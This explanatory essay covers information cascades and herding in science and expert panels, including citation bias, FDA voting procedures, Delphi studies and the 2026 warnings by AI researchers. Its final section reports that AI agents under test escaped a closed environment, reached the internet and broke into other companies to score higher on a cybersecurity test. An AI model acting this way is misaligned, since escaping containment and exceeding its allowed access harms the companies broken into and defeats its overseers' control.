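Authors who use language models to find references may make the problem worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found that each model's median genuine reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields.

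Prominent papers would then become even more prominent. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* that models also share preferences when they can't see which papers are popular. They showed eleven models random sets of 30 real papers on one machine learning topic, with false author names and no citation counts, and let them cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23 and 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with 16 percent if the models had picked at random. Models from three companies largely favored the same papers. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them completed most of the tasks.

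The models could not see each other's choices, so they were not copying one another. But if a thousand authors rely on the models, their reference lists may reflect something close to a single judgment.

### How far published statements influence later ones

Greenberg's method requires someone to read every paper, so it suits one claim at a time. Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006), in *Microparadigms*, used software to extract statements about molecular interactions from biology papers. According to Ganguli, in *Microparadigms in cell biology?*, they had 1.5 million statements about whether two proteins interact, taken from 150,000 articles. The team ordered the statements about each pair by date and estimated how much the earlier ones affected the later ones.

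They found that scientists gave their own data at least ten times as much weight as other people's findings. If these weights added up, it would take more than ten published statements to outweigh one of a scientist's own experiments. Participants in the urn experiments counted their own ball as only about two and a half balls. Yet the majority view still influenced scientists strongly, and in the team's simulations, a weaker influence from earlier statements gave a better chance of reaching the right answer. This is the information externality again, because later readers learn less from a paper whose author relied on the literature.

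About 95 percent of the statements reported that an interaction existed. Rzhetsky and colleagues calculated that, most likely, either fewer than 5 percent of the published results were false or more than 90 percent were. The statements alone were not enough to determine which.

Selective publication could also produce a one-sided literature. Nissen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* that once a field accepts a claim as fact, journal editors seldom want tests that merely confirm it. Scientists may also leave negative results unpublished. The published record would then look unanimous even if no scientist had influenced another.

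Rzhetsky proposed that an institution should regularly check samples of the literature, and later helped to do something similar. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large program of robotic experiments. For claims that rested on little more than a single paper, the experiments showed an effect in the same direction about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. That rate fits neither of the two extremes, but these were different claims, and errors in the robotic experiments would also have reduced the match.

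### Dietary fat and heart disease

In 1988 the American surgeon general said that the evidence against high-fat foods was more impressive than the evidence against tobacco in 1964. Tierney (2007) called this "ludicrous" in *Diet and Fat*, a *New York Times* column about a book by the journalist Gary Taubes. According to Tierney, the belief that fatty food shortens lives began as a guess based on poor data, and scientists repeatedly failed to confirm it. A few prominent people endorsed it anyway, and others assumed that they must know what they were talking about.

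Tierney illustrated the mechanism with a group in which 60 percent of members have evidence for the right answer, and put the chance of a mistaken consensus at about one in three. The basic model gives about the same result when p is 0.6. Unlike the people in that model, however, nutrition researchers could read one another's studies.

The counterargument is that evidence supported the consensus on saturated fat. Feeding experiments had shown that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, and studies that followed people for years had linked high cholesterol to heart disease. In 1984 a large trial found that lowering cholesterol with a drug reduced heart attacks. An expert who had read all this could have advised people to eat less saturated fat without deferring to anyone.

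This evidence supports the official advice on saturated fat and cholesterol much better than the surgeon general's warning about high-fat foods in general. A trial of nearly 49,000 American women tested a diet low in total fat and found no significant reduction in heart disease, but the results came out in 2006, long after the advice had become standard. The cascade account is therefore most plausible for the step from "saturated fat raises cholesterol" to "fat is bad for you", which resembles the way hypotheses became facts in Greenberg's network.

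Reviewers of the early research may also have been selective. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018), subtitled "Selective citation in reviews", used a similar method to examine reviews published between 1969 and 1984 and the trials they discussed, which tested cholesterol-lowering diets in heart patients. Selective citation makes a consensus less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were following each other. They may have believed the theory for good reasons and then neglected the trials that didn't fit.

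It is easy to call any unwelcome consensus a cascade. In a letter replying to Tierney, the advocacy group ACSH (2007) agreed that experts echo their peers, but added that people also want simple stories about good and bad foods. It then asked whether the campaign against trans fats was another cascade, but the case against trans fats has held up well since. The reversal on saturated fat could be a bandwagon too. Center for Health Journalism's *How to confuse the media and public* (2014) mocked that year's headlines announcing that butter was back.

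### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify its inputs. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines could not do some simple tasks. Research on neural networks declined, and most of the field worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s and now underlie the leading AI systems.

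The most famous of these tasks is "exclusive or", in which the machine should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A simple perceptron gives the inputs weights a and b, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the machine wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

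A network with an extra layer can do the task easily, so the proof left open what larger networks might learn. But Minsky and Papert expected that extending the perceptron would be "sterile". According to the cascade account, other researchers mistook this expectation for part of the proof. They saw respected colleagues abandon neural networks and did the same, and each departure made the approach look worse to students and funders.

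Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the official history, in which Minsky and Papert's proofs settled the matter by showing that progress on neural networks was impossible. Olazaran argues that this version prevailed because symbolic AI had become established, with its own leaders and its own way of distributing money, and that researchers rewrote the history once neural networks revived. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a Navy research official as saying that the Navy gave Rosenblatt much less money than another defense agency gave symbolic AI. If researchers left neural networks because of funding, they could have done so while privately thinking the field promising, which would be a payoff externality rather than a cascade.

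Computer hardware was another obstacle. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that the chips of the time made large neural networks too expensive, because a network needs many connections working in parallel, while an ordinary program can reuse one small processor. A researcher in 1970 could have believed that neural networks would eventually work and still have been right to study something else.

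The field's recovery fits this explanation better than a simple cascade. A fragile cascade should break after a little contrary evidence, and researchers knew early on that extra layers could overcome the "exclusive or" problem. But the revival came only after they had a practical method for training such networks and much faster computers. Deference may still have mattered, particularly for people outside the field who couldn't judge the mathematics. To measure it, historians would need to know what researchers privately thought of neural networks before and after the book appeared.

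### When agreement comes too soon

A field can't investigate everything, and early agreement lets its members share methods and build on each other's work. But they may also stop testing an alternative that would have turned out better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this trade-off in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

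In Zollman's models, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, such as an old treatment and a new one. They use whichever they think is better, see how often it works, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. A method produces new evidence only while someone is using it. If early results happen to make the new treatment look bad and everyone hears about them, everyone may drop it, and nobody will discover the mistake.

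Less communication can help keep a better treatment from being abandoned too early. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60 percent of the time. Two doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and each will give it up if it works for fewer than half of the patients whose results they see. If they pool their results, there is a 13 percent chance that both give it up. If each sees only their own results, the chance is under 3 percent, because both have to be unlucky. A doctor who continues can convince the other later.

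The same separation is harmful if the new treatment is worse. If it works only 40 percent of the time, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one isolated doctor continues with it, compared with 24 percent if they pool their results.

Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed faster, while groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method. Stubborn scientists could also keep an alternative in use long enough to test it properly. When scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, however, the group took far too long to agree. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria. Others did not show that it was right until the 1980s.

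Later simulations by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equally good, there are few scientists, and each collects little data. When evidence is plentiful, sharing it is better. Mandler, an economist, describes how fast communication can also do harm by letting scientists know what others are working on. They can then build on a colleague's success, when otherwise they might have had to start something new and risky.

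### Signs of independent tests

Readers can learn little from the number of papers that support a claim until someone traces those papers back to their data. In Greenberg's network, hundreds of citations led back to four papers from one laboratory. A consensus is more reliable if its supporting papers draw on several sets of data, and if the evidence would still support the claim without the most-cited laboratory or review.

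The teams behind the data should also have little in common. Danchev and colleagues found that claims were more likely to match the robotic experiments when the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods and drew on different earlier research. Widely supported claims from a centralized community, in which a few scientists wrote many of the papers, were about as likely to match as claims from a single paper. With decentralized support, their predicted chance of a match was about 45 percent higher. This may be partly because outsiders can find robust effects more easily, although the researchers adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions.

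Some disagreement between papers can be reassuring because it suggests that the groups worked independently. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for papers by separate teams. If independent groups test a claim with imperfect methods, some should occasionally get the wrong answer, and journals should publish those results. Reviews should then cite them and explain why they don't overturn the claim.

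Readers can also compare the claim in recent papers with its original wording. If "rare in hospital patients" has become "rare", or "may" has disappeared, someone should be able to name the experiment that justified the change.

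## Speaking order, simultaneous votes and anonymity in expert panels

Nobody controls the order in which scientists publish, but whoever runs an expert panel can decide who speaks first and whether members see each other's answers before giving their own. These choices can change the panel's verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

### Who should speak first

Some military courts take votes from the most junior officer first and the most senior last. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, quote a similar rule from the Talmud that judges in capital cases should begin with the side benches, where the lesser judges sat. US Supreme Court justices also used to vote in ascending order of seniority, reportedly to protect newer members from pressure. A junior member who speaks first can't defer to a senior colleague's opinion, and the senior colleague may know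 enough to disagree with the juniors.

Suppose a panel of three must say whether a drug is safe, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Two junior members each have evidence that the drug is unsafe. Each junior's evidence is right 65 percent of the time, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.86. The senior member has evidence that the drug is safe, which is right 70 percent of the time and shifts the odds by a factor of 2.33. Someone who saw all three pieces of evidence would put the odds at about 1.5 to 1 that the drug is unsafe.

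| Senior member's place | Opinions, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Safe, safe, safe | 3 to 0 for safe |
| Second | Unsafe, safe, unsafe | 2 to 1 for unsafe |
| Third | Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | 3 to 0 for unsafe |

If the senior member speaks first, the odds are 2.33 to 1 that the drug is safe. A junior's contrary evidence lowers the odds only to 1.26 to 1, so both juniors also say "safe". If the juniors speak first, their opinions put the odds at 3.4 to 1 that the drug is unsafe, and the senior member agrees with them. The same evidence can therefore produce a unanimous vote for either verdict. Over many such cases, the majority is right 70 percent of the time if the senior member speaks first and 74 percent if the senior member speaks second or third.

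Having the senior member speak second is slightly better than having them speak third, although both orders lead to the same decisions. If the senior member, who is the best informed, speaks last and the juniors agree, nobody learns what the senior member's evidence was, whereas if the senior member speaks second, only a junior's evidence can go unheard. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the best-informed of three people should speak second if the other two's combined evidence is stronger than their own, and last if it isn't. The experts in their model want to look well informed, but because their errors are independent, they copy each other in the same circumstances as people who only want to be right.

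With four people, speaking in order of increasing expertise can lead to a worse decision. In one of the paper's examples, the members' evidence is right about 62, 64, 74 and 83 percent of the time. Suppose the three weaker members have evidence that a drug is safe, and the strongest has evidence that it isn't. The three weaker members' combined evidence is stronger, so the decision should be "safe". But after the first two say "safe", the third would say "safe" whatever their evidence was, so listeners learn nothing from that opinion. The fourth then says "unsafe", and someone who understands this should side with the fourth despite the 3 to 1 vote. If the third and fourth members had swapped places, the last opinion would have revealed that member's evidence and changed the decision back to "safe". The better order leads to the right decision only about two percentage points more often.

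No order can recover all the useful evidence from five people who are almost equally well informed, because once the first two agree, nobody else's evidence is strong enough to matter. Ottaviani and Sørensen also give an example in which replacing one member with a better-informed one makes the panel's advice worse, even if the organizer then chooses the best order. They conclude that no simple rule works for every panel. An organizer would also rarely know the members' relative accuracy well enough to choose the best order for a particular panel.

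Simultaneous votes reveal members' evidence when both answers start out equally likely, but they can hide it when one answer is the favorite. Suppose everyone begins 65 percent sure that a drug is safe. A member whose evidence is right 60 percent of the time would vote "safe" even with evidence of danger, and a simultaneous vote would hide that evidence. If a colleague whose evidence is right 70 percent of the time first said "unsafe", the probability of safety would fall to 44 percent, and the less accurate member's vote would then depend on their own evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore suggest that a few people might speak openly first, with the rest voting together once opinion is evenly balanced.

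### The American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how its advisory committees vote, which let researchers compare the two methods. The agency asks these committees of outside experts for advice on its most difficult drug applications. A standard committee has 11 members, who spend a day discussing the data in public and then vote on yes-or-no questions. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice but usually does.

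Until 2007, FDA panel members voted aloud in turn around the table. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a doctor whom the chair asked in 1999 to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx for safety reasons five years later, and critics accused the FDA of being too easy on drug companies.

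Members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously since July 30, 2007, at first by raising their hands and later electronically. In the guidance that changed the procedure, the FDA cited concern that voting in turn could compromise the result. After voting, each member states their vote for the record and can explain it. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call this "secret-public voting" because members don't see each other's votes while casting their own, but everyone sees them afterwards.

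Critics had already noticed how often the committees agreed. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) covers 38 votes, of which 17 were unanimous. Newham and Midjord later used meeting transcripts to collect 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Under the old procedure, 48 percent of questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29 percent under the new one. The average majority fell by less, from 87 to 84 percent.

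Experts who have watched the same presentations will often agree without copying, so Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to distinguish copying from independent agreement. In the model, each member has private evidence about the right answer, and some members also take account of the votes before theirs. Nobody can copy in a simultaneous vote, so those votes help to show how good the members' evidence is and how cautious they are. The order of yes and no votes under the old procedure can then be used to estimate how many members were influenced by earlier votes.

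By one estimate, about half of the committee members took earlier votes into account, and about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. A herd vote is one where the member would have voted the other way if they had ignored the earlier votes. On an 11-member committee, that is about one vote per question. The share of herd votes is much lower than one half because earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own evidence or weren't one-sided enough to outweigh it.

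Even one herd vote per question can greatly change how much agreement a result appears to show. In Newham and Midjord's simulation of an evenly balanced question, herding raised the chance of a unanimous vote from 9 to 25 percent, because the last dissenter often voted with the majority instead. But about half of the members of these committees always voted on their own evidence, like the "revealers" described earlier, so even late votes were informative and the committees were not in a full cascade.

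Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 percent versus 38 percent). Their evidence was less accurate on average, so some of this deference may have been sensible. Newham and Midjord calculate that committees are more likely to reach the right assessment when members vote simultaneously, especially if their evidence is weak.

### What else changed in 2007

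A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new voting order from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. The FDA also made it harder for experts with financial ties to drug companies to serve on committees, so the mix of members may have changed. Members also could no longer qualify a vote while casting it. Under the old procedure, a member might explain a "yes" in a way that changed what later members thought they were voting on. Urfalino and Costa argue that people have underestimated the effect of ending these spoken votes.

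The discussions before the vote may have changed too. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that, across 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 percent after the voting procedure changed. Members also discussed a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. When the researchers controlled for the variety of the discussion, the direct effect of the voting procedure fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that members who knew they wouldn't hear others' votes and reasons tried harder to find out what their colleagues knew during the discussion.

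If that is right, some of the unanimity that looks like herding came from narrow discussions that gave everyone the same information. But the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the figures, because committees were not randomly assigned to wide or narrow discussions. A more complicated drug could both widen the discussion and divide the vote.

The same study found that committees recommended slightly more drugs under the new procedure, but fewer of those drugs were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. This is the most direct evidence that the advice improved, but it too depends on a before-and-after comparison, so stricter conflict-of-interest rules or better applications could also explain the result.

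Medical device panels made a similar change in 2010, with less obvious results. Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, compared 37 panels before the change with 52 after it. They expected votes to become more evenly split, but the average share of "yes" votes rose from 71 to 80 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The FDA had also replaced the single question of whether to approve a device with separate questions about safety, effectiveness, and whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

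The average share of "yes" votes is a poor measure of disagreement. It would be 71 percent if every panel split 71 to 29, but also if every panel was unanimous and 71 percent of them favored the device. Gibbs and Gibbs also report how much the share varied between panels, which allows a rough estimate of how often two members of the same panel voted differently. The estimate is about 18 percent before the change. Afterwards it is about 15 percent for safety, 21 percent for effectiveness, and 23 percent for whether the benefits outweighed the risks, the question closest to the old one. These differences are also small, but they don't support the conclusion that panels became more united.

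Seating can matter even when people vote simultaneously. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee (2013) studied one device panel's meetings that ended in a divided vote. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, under both sequential and simultaneous voting. A simple cascade predicts the opposite, because dissenters should vote before the cascade starts. But the study excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. The result for simultaneous votes suggests that speaking order in the discussion has its own effect, which changing the voting procedure can't remove.

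### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps experts apart throughout. In the first round, each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with anonymous reasons for them, and ask the experts to answer again. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

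In an early experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest first estimate was about a hundred times the lowest, but the highest final estimate was only two or three times the lowest. Nobody could check whether the final estimates were closer to the truth.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruiting 272 experts to assess 24 risks, from cyberattacks to unemployment, over the following five years. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing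 with it.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw anonymous comments, summaries of those comments and charts of everyone's ratings, and could revise their own answers. In November they did the same with the October results. The survey filled in each person's previous answers in advance, so someone who did nothing kept the same rating. 214 people (79 percent) completed all three rounds.

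Assuming companies and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk.

The article's main results are the final ratings and don't show how far ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from them whether the experts agreed from the start or came to agree after seeing each other's answers. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to find out.

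Some experts' comments show that they changed their minds. One decided "after further reflection" that governments and regulators were highly responsible for AI systems that work worse for some groups of people. Another raised the vulnerability ratings of some AI companies after thinking about lawsuits. Others resisted the majority view. One wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", and another argued that the majority had misunderstood what developers could do about misinformation. Saeri and colleagues selected these comments to illustrate a range of views, so they don't show how common each response was.

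Agreement on vulnerability was strongest at the top of the five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the items with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Part of this gap follows from how the researchers defined consensus. They required at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to be exactly on it (a supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent). The median can be 5 only if at least half of the experts chose 5, so any item with that median nearly meets the second requirement. A median of 3 can occur with far fewer experts choosing 3.

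### Learning or conformity?

Anonymity makes it harder to punish people for disagreeing, but it doesn't stop them from inferring that the majority must know something. This inference is much safer in a Delphi study than in a cascade, because everyone answers the first round alone. Experts may therefore be right to join the majority, but their agreement in the second round adds no evidence beyond the first. An outsider should judge the strength of the evidence by the first-round answers, even if the final ones are more accurate.

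Organizers could distinguish learning from conformity by showing some experts only the panel's ratings and others only the reasons. Experts who revise their ratings as much after seeing only numbers as after reading good arguments are probably following the crowd, though this may still be rational. Questions with known answers provide a stronger test, because researchers can check whether the revisions are closer to the truth.

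In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in a given year. The students were in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Those who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

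This is bad news for someone who relies on the group's average, but it doesn't mean that the individuals learned nothing. The errors satisfy an exact equation:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, for an average of 110. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 105, 110 and 115. The average is still 110, so the group is no more accurate, but the individuals' average squared error has fallen from 967 to 117. If estimates get closer together and their average stays equally accurate, the individuals must have become more accurate on average.

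The example also shows that revising guesses can narrow their range until it excludes the right answer. The first three guesses ranged from 80 to 150, which included the right answer, but the revised guesses ranged from 105 to 115, which did not. The spread of the first set was therefore a better guide to uncertainty.

For *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to answer questions such as how many calories a meal contained. Everyone answered three times. Some groups worked without seeing other people's answers, while in the others, people saw the average answer of those they were connected to before they answered again. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. In centralized networks, where one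 person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, so the outcome depended on whether that person was right.

The average improved in decentralized networks because people with better first estimates tended to change them less. Suppose the right answer is again 100, and three people guess 100, 130 and 160. The first person doesn't move, and the other two each move halfway towards the average of their colleagues' guesses. The new guesses are 100, 130 and 137.5, and the group's average falls from 130 to 122.5. If the person who guessed 160 had stayed put instead and the other two had moved, the average would have risen.

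The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Nobody was more central than anyone else in Lorenz and colleagues' groups either, but their averages didn't reliably improve. Group size and the choice of questions may also have mattered.

For an expert panel, the important condition is that the members who are right are also the hardest to sway. This is plausible for questions on which experts often get feedback on their accuracy. It is much less certain for questions such as the chance of an AI catastrophe in five years, where stubbornness may have more to do with temperament. A chair or famous expert whom everyone listens to could also influence the panel as the central person did in the experiment, making its judgment better or worse.

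### Reporting your own reading separately

An expert can report both what their own evidence suggests and what they believe after taking other people's views into account. Some forecasters call the first an "independent impression" and the second an "all-things-considered view". In the basic cascade model, a third doctor who gets a negative signal after two colleagues have adopted the drug would say, "My own evidence puts the chance that the drug works at 40 percent, but because of my colleagues' choices I believe it is 60." The doctor could still prescribe the drug, and the next doctor would learn about the negative signal.

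Reporting both an expert's own estimate and their updated one also prevents double counting. Suppose the first expert's evidence gives a claim a 60 percent chance of being true. The second expert has equally strong evidence in favor and, after hearing the first, announces 69 percent. A listener who treats 60 and 69 percent as separate judgments will combine them to get 77 percent, counting the first expert's evidence twice. If the second expert had also said that their own evidence alone gave 60 percent, the listener would have reached the correct figure of 69 percent.

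People may not know where their opinions came from. An expert who has heard colleagues discuss a risk for years can't easily imagine what they would have thought otherwise. Two experts who have read the same report may both describe a conclusion drawn from it as their own. An expert who fears looking incompetent can shift their first answer towards the majority as easily as their second.

Recording each expert's first answer before any discussion is useful. The first round of a Delphi study already does this, so organizers could publish its results next to the final ones with little extra work. A committee could do the same by having members write down a probability and a reason before the meeting. Members may then be reluctant to change their answers, but readers could at least see who had changed theirs.

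### Lost reasons, lost accountability and shared errors

A simultaneous vote prevents members from copying each other, but also from being persuaded by what a colleague says while voting. If a member explaining a vote points out a flaw in the trial that nobody else noticed, the others have already voted. The chair can reduce this problem by making sure members give their reasons in the discussion beforehand, although they then hear each other's opinions before voting.

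A yes-or-no count also leaves out most of what the experts think. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, FDA Commissioner Robert Califf proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes" and emphasizing discussion more. But without a vote, outsiders have to guess how many members support each view, and the most forceful speaker may seem to represent the whole committee.

Delphi studies collect experts' reasons, but the experts usually can't question each other about them. The studies also depend on whoever writes the summaries. In the AI study, a language model summarized the comments, and the experts could open the originals underneath. Those who read only the summary got their colleagues' reasoning secondhand, and any distortion in it would have reached all of them at once.

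Secret and anonymous answers make it harder to hold experts to account. The FDA rejects secret ballots for its committees because it wants the public to know which expert holds which opinion. In 2005, after a committee narrowly supported keeping the painkiller Bextra on the market and letting Vioxx return, the *New York Times* found that ten of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. With a secret ballot, nobody could have checked how those ten voted. But Urfalino and Costa point out that people have long defended secret voting because it protects voters from anyone who might threaten or reward them.

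University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presents the AI study's anonymity as a way to limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity frees experts from having to please an employer. But although many panelists appear as co-authors, their individual answers are anonymous, so readers can't see whether people with a stake in AI companies or in regulation rated the risks differently. Publishing separate averages for each type of employer would give readers some of that information without identifying anyone, if the groups were large enough.

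None of these procedures can correct errors that the experts bring with them. People who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never see each other's answers. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between any two experts' errors is 0.2, the average of 272 experts is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. Recruiting more experts can't raise the equivalent number of independent experts above 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

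The AI study gives some reason to expect such a correlation, because some experts joined after colleagues nominated them and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the formula suggests that the choice of people can matter more than their number. Twelve experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 are worth nearly eight independent experts, while 272 experts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth only about five.

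## The 2026 warnings by AI researchers

The experts in the Delphi study of AI risk gave their first answers alone, but the AI researchers who warned the public in the summer and fall of 2026 spoke one after another, and each could see what earlier speakers had said. That makes a cascade possible, but whether one occurred depends on what later speakers would have said and believed without the earlier warnings.

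### The sequence

On July 21, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Some in the industry were already uneasy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

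A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI may soon do AI research itself, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first evening. The statement's page later listed 1,171, and Willison, a software developer, reported 1,324 by August 2.

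On August 26, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a 91-page investigation of the break-in, and Platformer described alarmed reactions within hours. In early September, OpenAI leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, also warned publicly about the speed of progress.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the two best-known replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, known as alignment, wrote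 that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that AI developers believe extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that senior staff are generally the most worried.

Reports disagree about the day of the resignation post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates it to Monday, VandeHei and Allen to Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, to Wednesday, September 9. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the number of Coxon's first post corresponds to 5:04 p.m. in California on Tuesday, September 8. It was already September 9 in Europe, which may explain the later date, but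 Monday is wrong. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, and Marks a little over six hours after it.

Four days later, on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher welcomed the leaders' proposals but argued that slowing down wouldn't be enough.

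### What later voices added

Coxon's post affected who spoke and when. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon's post, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Journalists then attributed individual researchers' statements to the group. The headline of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, is plural, although the phrase came from one person. VandeHei and Allen wrote that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon had given that deadline, and he was describing what other people believed. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, and Marks referred to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". The blogger paddo also reported Hubinger's figure as over 10 percent "this decade", which shortens ten years to about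 four. These changes took less than a week, while the same kind of drift took years in the beta amyloid papers that Greenberg studied.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport finds the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks are firsthand witnesses to whether people at Anthropic fear extinction, so their replies were new evidence on that question. The replies added less evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at the same company and probably knew much of the same evidence. Hubinger and Marks also chose to reply, so their replies don't show how common their view was at Anthropic. By one count the company had 5,567 employees, so more than fifty people could have endorsed Coxon's post even if only one in a hundred agreed with him.

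The July statement is harder to analyze as a sequence of decisions. About 86 percent of those who signed by August 2 had signed by the first evening, before they could see how the public would react. But employees had circulated the statement beforehand, so many of these early signers may have known who else was signing. Without a record of the order in which people signed and the names each had seen, outsiders can't tell how many followed others.

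A signature is also a coarse action, so a count of names does not distinguish between signers with different views. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) praised the letter's wording because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed yet or endorsing a particular view of the risks. One OpenAI signer thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while another opposed stopping.

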